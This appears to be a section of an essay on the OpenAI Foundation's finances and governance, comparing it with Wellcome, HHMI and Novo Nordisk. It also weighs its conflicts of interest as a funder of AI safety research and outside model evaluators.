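Wellcome, HHMI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation also began with a company, but they differ in what they did with it.

| | Wellcome Trust | HHMI | Novo Nordisk Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it sell the shares? | Yes; it sold its company in steps from 1986 to 1995 | Yes; it sold the whole company in 1985 | Some, but it keeps enough votes for control | Not yet on a stock market |
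| Are its investments diversified? | Yes | Yes | Partly; about two thirds is in two companies | Hardly at all |
| Who sits on both boards? | Nobody, since it no longer owns the company | Nobody since the sale; before it, Hughes controlled both | One man chairs both the foundation and Novo Nordisk | Most of the foundation's directors |
| Could the research hurt the company? | Not seriously since the sale | Hardly; the company made military equipment | Yes, by helping a rival drug, though it may also help the company | Yes, by exposing faults in its models or supporting stricter rules |

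The OpenAI Foundation's finances most resemble those of HHMI before 1985, when HHMI owned a valuable company but had little cash to spend. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. OpenAI loses money, so it is unlikely to pay dividends. The foundation has since paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, which it presumably raised by selling some shares, borrowing, or getting money from the company or its investors.

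The OpenAI Foundation can solve this problem more easily than Wellcome could. When Wellcome sold shares, it also gave up votes. The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from special voting rights, so it could sell many of its ordinary shares and stay in control. If it sold 4 percent of its remaining shares every year, a 22 percent stake would shrink to about 15 percent in ten years.

A stock market listing would make such sales much simpler, but OpenAI has postponed it. The company filed confidentially in June 2026 and now plans to list in 2027, but has set no date. It dropped its plans for 2026 over worries about its finances and a general slowdown in the AI industry, according to UA.News' *Виторг OpenAI майже на 20% відстав від внутрішнього прогнозу*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links up to $40 billion a year in future giving to two listings,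 presumably those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Novo Nordisk's foundation has lasted without selling the company, but Novo Nordisk is profitable and pays regular dividends. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The $122 billion it raised in March would cover both years if investors paid all of it in cash, but OpenAI would soon need profits or more investors after that.

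### Reasons to expect it to last

The stake is so large that the foundation could remain important to AI safety even if OpenAI did badly. If its value fell 80 percent from $167 billion, the remaining $33 billion could still fund $1.3 billion in grants a year at a 4 percent payout. OpenAI would only have to survive as a moderately successful company, though in a bankruptcy shareholders usually get nothing.

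The foundation also owns its shares already, whereas the promises of Anthropic's founders and employees are mostly non-binding or depend on later gifts. The foundation's money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, and on Anthropic. Since OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, one may gain when the other loses. When the Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI was about 20 percent short of its revenue target, many technology shares fell sharply, but Anthropic's hardly moved. But if investors lost faith in AI as a whole, both sources of money would shrink together.

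The foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity, which gives it a reason to stay involved in AI. But the mission is broad enough to include Alzheimer's research, so the foundation could follow it for fifty years without funding any more safety research.

Its choice of staff is mixed evidence. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the disease programme, oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient. Zaremba spent over a decade at OpenAI, mostly building its technology, so he knows the models well but has less grantmaking experience. Christiano may be the most promising choice for AI safety. He calls alignment "a difficult technical problem", and his seat on the safety committee gives him some influence over the company as well as the grants.

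### Would it pay for research that hurts OpenAI?

The foundation has the same conflict of interest as donors who own Anthropic shares. Suppose it gives an evaluator $10 million, and the evaluator finds a fault that delays a new model and lowers OpenAI's value by 1 percent. The foundation's $167 billion in assets would fall by about $1.7 billion, or 170 times the grant. Even if nobody orders the evaluator to be lenient, grantmakers who know this might prefer research on problems common to all companies, and an evaluator that wants another grant might soften its wording.

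The foundation can reply that hiding a fault would be bad business. If the fault later caused a disaster, OpenAI might lose far more than 1 percent of its value, and the warrant pays off only if the company is worth a great deal in 2040. This argument is good for dangers that would ruin OpenAI, but weaker for harms that fall mostly on other people or appear only after the foundation has sold many of its shares.

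OpenAI's treatment of outside evaluators shows how the conflict could work in practice. In November 2026 the company let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and safeguards. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they give less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

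OpenAI already controls what these evaluators can see. If the foundation became their main funder, a group made up mostly of the company's board members would also control much of their income. METR could turn down the money, but a smaller organisation might not be able to afford to.

Critics also doubt that the foundation sees AI safety the way the field does. "There is no way to align fire," Zaremba told Heath, arguing that society must become resilient to the effects of AI. Heath takes "resilience" to mean that OpenAI regards progress in AI as inevitable. A funder with that view has little reason to support research on slowing it down. But Zaremba also writes that alignment remains critical and central to the foundation's work, and OpenAI's leaders have argued for shared limits on the pace of development. A grant to study such limits would help answer the criticism.

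A milder version of the complaint about the Novo Nordisk Foundation applies to the community grants, because teaching people to use AI may create customers for OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation says its grantees can choose any company's tools, or none.

Others question whether the charity controls the company. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued Altman and others, accusing them of betraying the non-profit's mission for profit. In March 2026 the case was due to go to trial in California. The foundation still described itself as controlling the company in September. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people focus on whether OpenAI's wealth will serve charity, but that it matters just as much whether its products serve humanity as the founders intended.

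California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a more specific accusation when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the breach of Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and said the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But if Bonta is right, the foundation failed to use powers that could have done more for safety than its grants.

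OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, so if the foundation used those powers to move 1 percent of that to safety, it would provide about $190 million a year, more than the $130 million in grants for all four areas of AI resilience. A foundation that cared about safety would want to use its control before turning to grants. The planned listing may make this harder. In December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that investors would soon be watching the company's results more closely. He said most projects should aim to pay off within about six months, which is less time than much alignment research takes.

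The foundation could reduce the conflict by giving some of its shares to a separate grantmaker with no OpenAI directors on its board. If it gave away $10 billion in shares, about 6 percent of its assets, the grantmaker could sell them gradually and diversify. At a 4 percent payout, the grantmaker could then spend $400 million a year on AI safety, more than Coefficient committed in 2025. Neither a fall in OpenAI's share price nor a displeased OpenAI director could easily stop that spending.
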